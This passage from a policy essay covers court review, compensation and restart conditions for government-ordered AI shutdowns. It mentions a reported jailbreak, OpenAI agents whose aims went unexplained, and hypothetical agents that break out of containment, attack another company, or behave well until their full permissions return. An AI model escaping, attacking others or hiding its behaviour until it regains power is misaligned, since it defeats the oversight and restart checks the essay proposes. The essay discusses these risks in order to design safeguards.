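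Constitutional claims are a blunt way to review a shutdown. Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update* summarises Ben Vagle's argument about what could happen if courts treated model weights as protected speech. If the government lost a case, officials could be unable to regulate the release of weights for some time. If it won, they could restrict models with few checks. A law written for emergency stops would let a judge consider the narrower question of whether the evidence justified a particular stop and its length.

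Ordinary litigation is also too slow for a halted business. In October 2026 Anthropic was still asking a federal appeals court to rehear its case about the Pentagon's label, according to Dog Shirt Daily's *A Proposed Canada Projection Operation*. The court could have seven days to decide whether a pause should continue. Before any emergency, it could appoint technical advisers and clear them to see secret evidence. Judges would sometimes get a rushed case wrong, so either side should be able to return with new evidence.

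### Compensation and independent evidence

Private parties who ask a federal court for an emergency order usually have to put up money to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrongful. The federal government is exempt. Making it pay for needless stops would protect companies and users, and might make officials more careful about whom they stop.

Making the agency pay for needless shutdowns could also make officials too reluctant to order one. If a needless shutdown cost users $10 million a day and lasted 18 days, the agency would owe $180 million, but a catastrophe it failed to prevent would not come out of its budget. Officials would then have the same incentive to wait as the board member who feared bad press. Congress could avoid this by paying claims from general funds. It could also compensate the people and businesses that depended on the system before paying its owner,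 especially if the owner's carelessness had caused the alarm.

People may soon need this protection more. Dog Shirt Daily's *The Show Today is Canceled* summarises an essay by Ziad Reslan and two co-authors, who expect losing access to AI to become more like losing electricity or a telephone line. They conclude that restrictions call for an explanation, fair procedures and a means of redress. A small business that had moved its accounts to one AI system would have a strong claim to all three, even if it had no connection with the dispute.

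Compensation works only if someone can establish whether the stop was needless, which requires evidence that neither side controls. In June, the government's technical judgement came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the department that issued the order, and Anthropic provided its own evidence. An outside laboratory with standing access to the models could have rerun Amazon's test over the weekend, but this arrangement would have given more people access to dangerous capabilities and required paying experts to be on call.

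### What a restart should require

Perez praises the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for proceeding in steps and depending on evidence. A restart should depend on a known cause, a tested repair, an outside check and a return in stages.

Before a system is restarted, investigators should be able to explain why the alarm went off. OpenAI's restart on 7 July did not meet this standard, because staff had fixed one software flaw without working out what the agents were trying to do. Anthropic had a much clearer cause to work on from Amazon's report.

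The repair needs a test that it could fail. Anthropic says the new classifier it trained blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but admits that it also interrupts more harmless programming work. A tester should measure both effects, because a repair that blocked every request would pass any test of safety.

Someone other than the system's owner should then repeat the test. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the case for the suspension looks weaker. CAISI could help settle the matter by publishing its results.

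A staged return limits the harm if the repair does not work. Fable 5's return was less gradual than it looks, because the early stage in June involved Mythos 5, the version for selected organisations. Fable 5 went from no public users to users worldwide in a day. Returning that quickly was reasonable if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic believes, but it would be reckless for an agent that had attacked another company.

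Each stage of a restart must be long enough to reveal the fault. Suppose an agent's repair has failed and it still breaks out in one task out of 100,000. A first stage of 10,000 tasks would reveal this only about 10% of the time, while 300,000 tasks would reveal it about 95% of the time. Even a long stage would miss an agent that behaved well until it regained its full powers, so the permissions that could allow the most damage, such as access to the open internet, should be restored last.

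The halting authority should not decide alone whether the conditions for restarting are met, since it could then keep a system off for political reasons or to extract favours. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing and significant computing power. Anthropic does not describe these promises as conditions of the restart, and some of them continue earlier work, but a company that has just lost its best product is in a poor position to refuse. If the original order states the conditions for restarting, a judge can hold officials to them.
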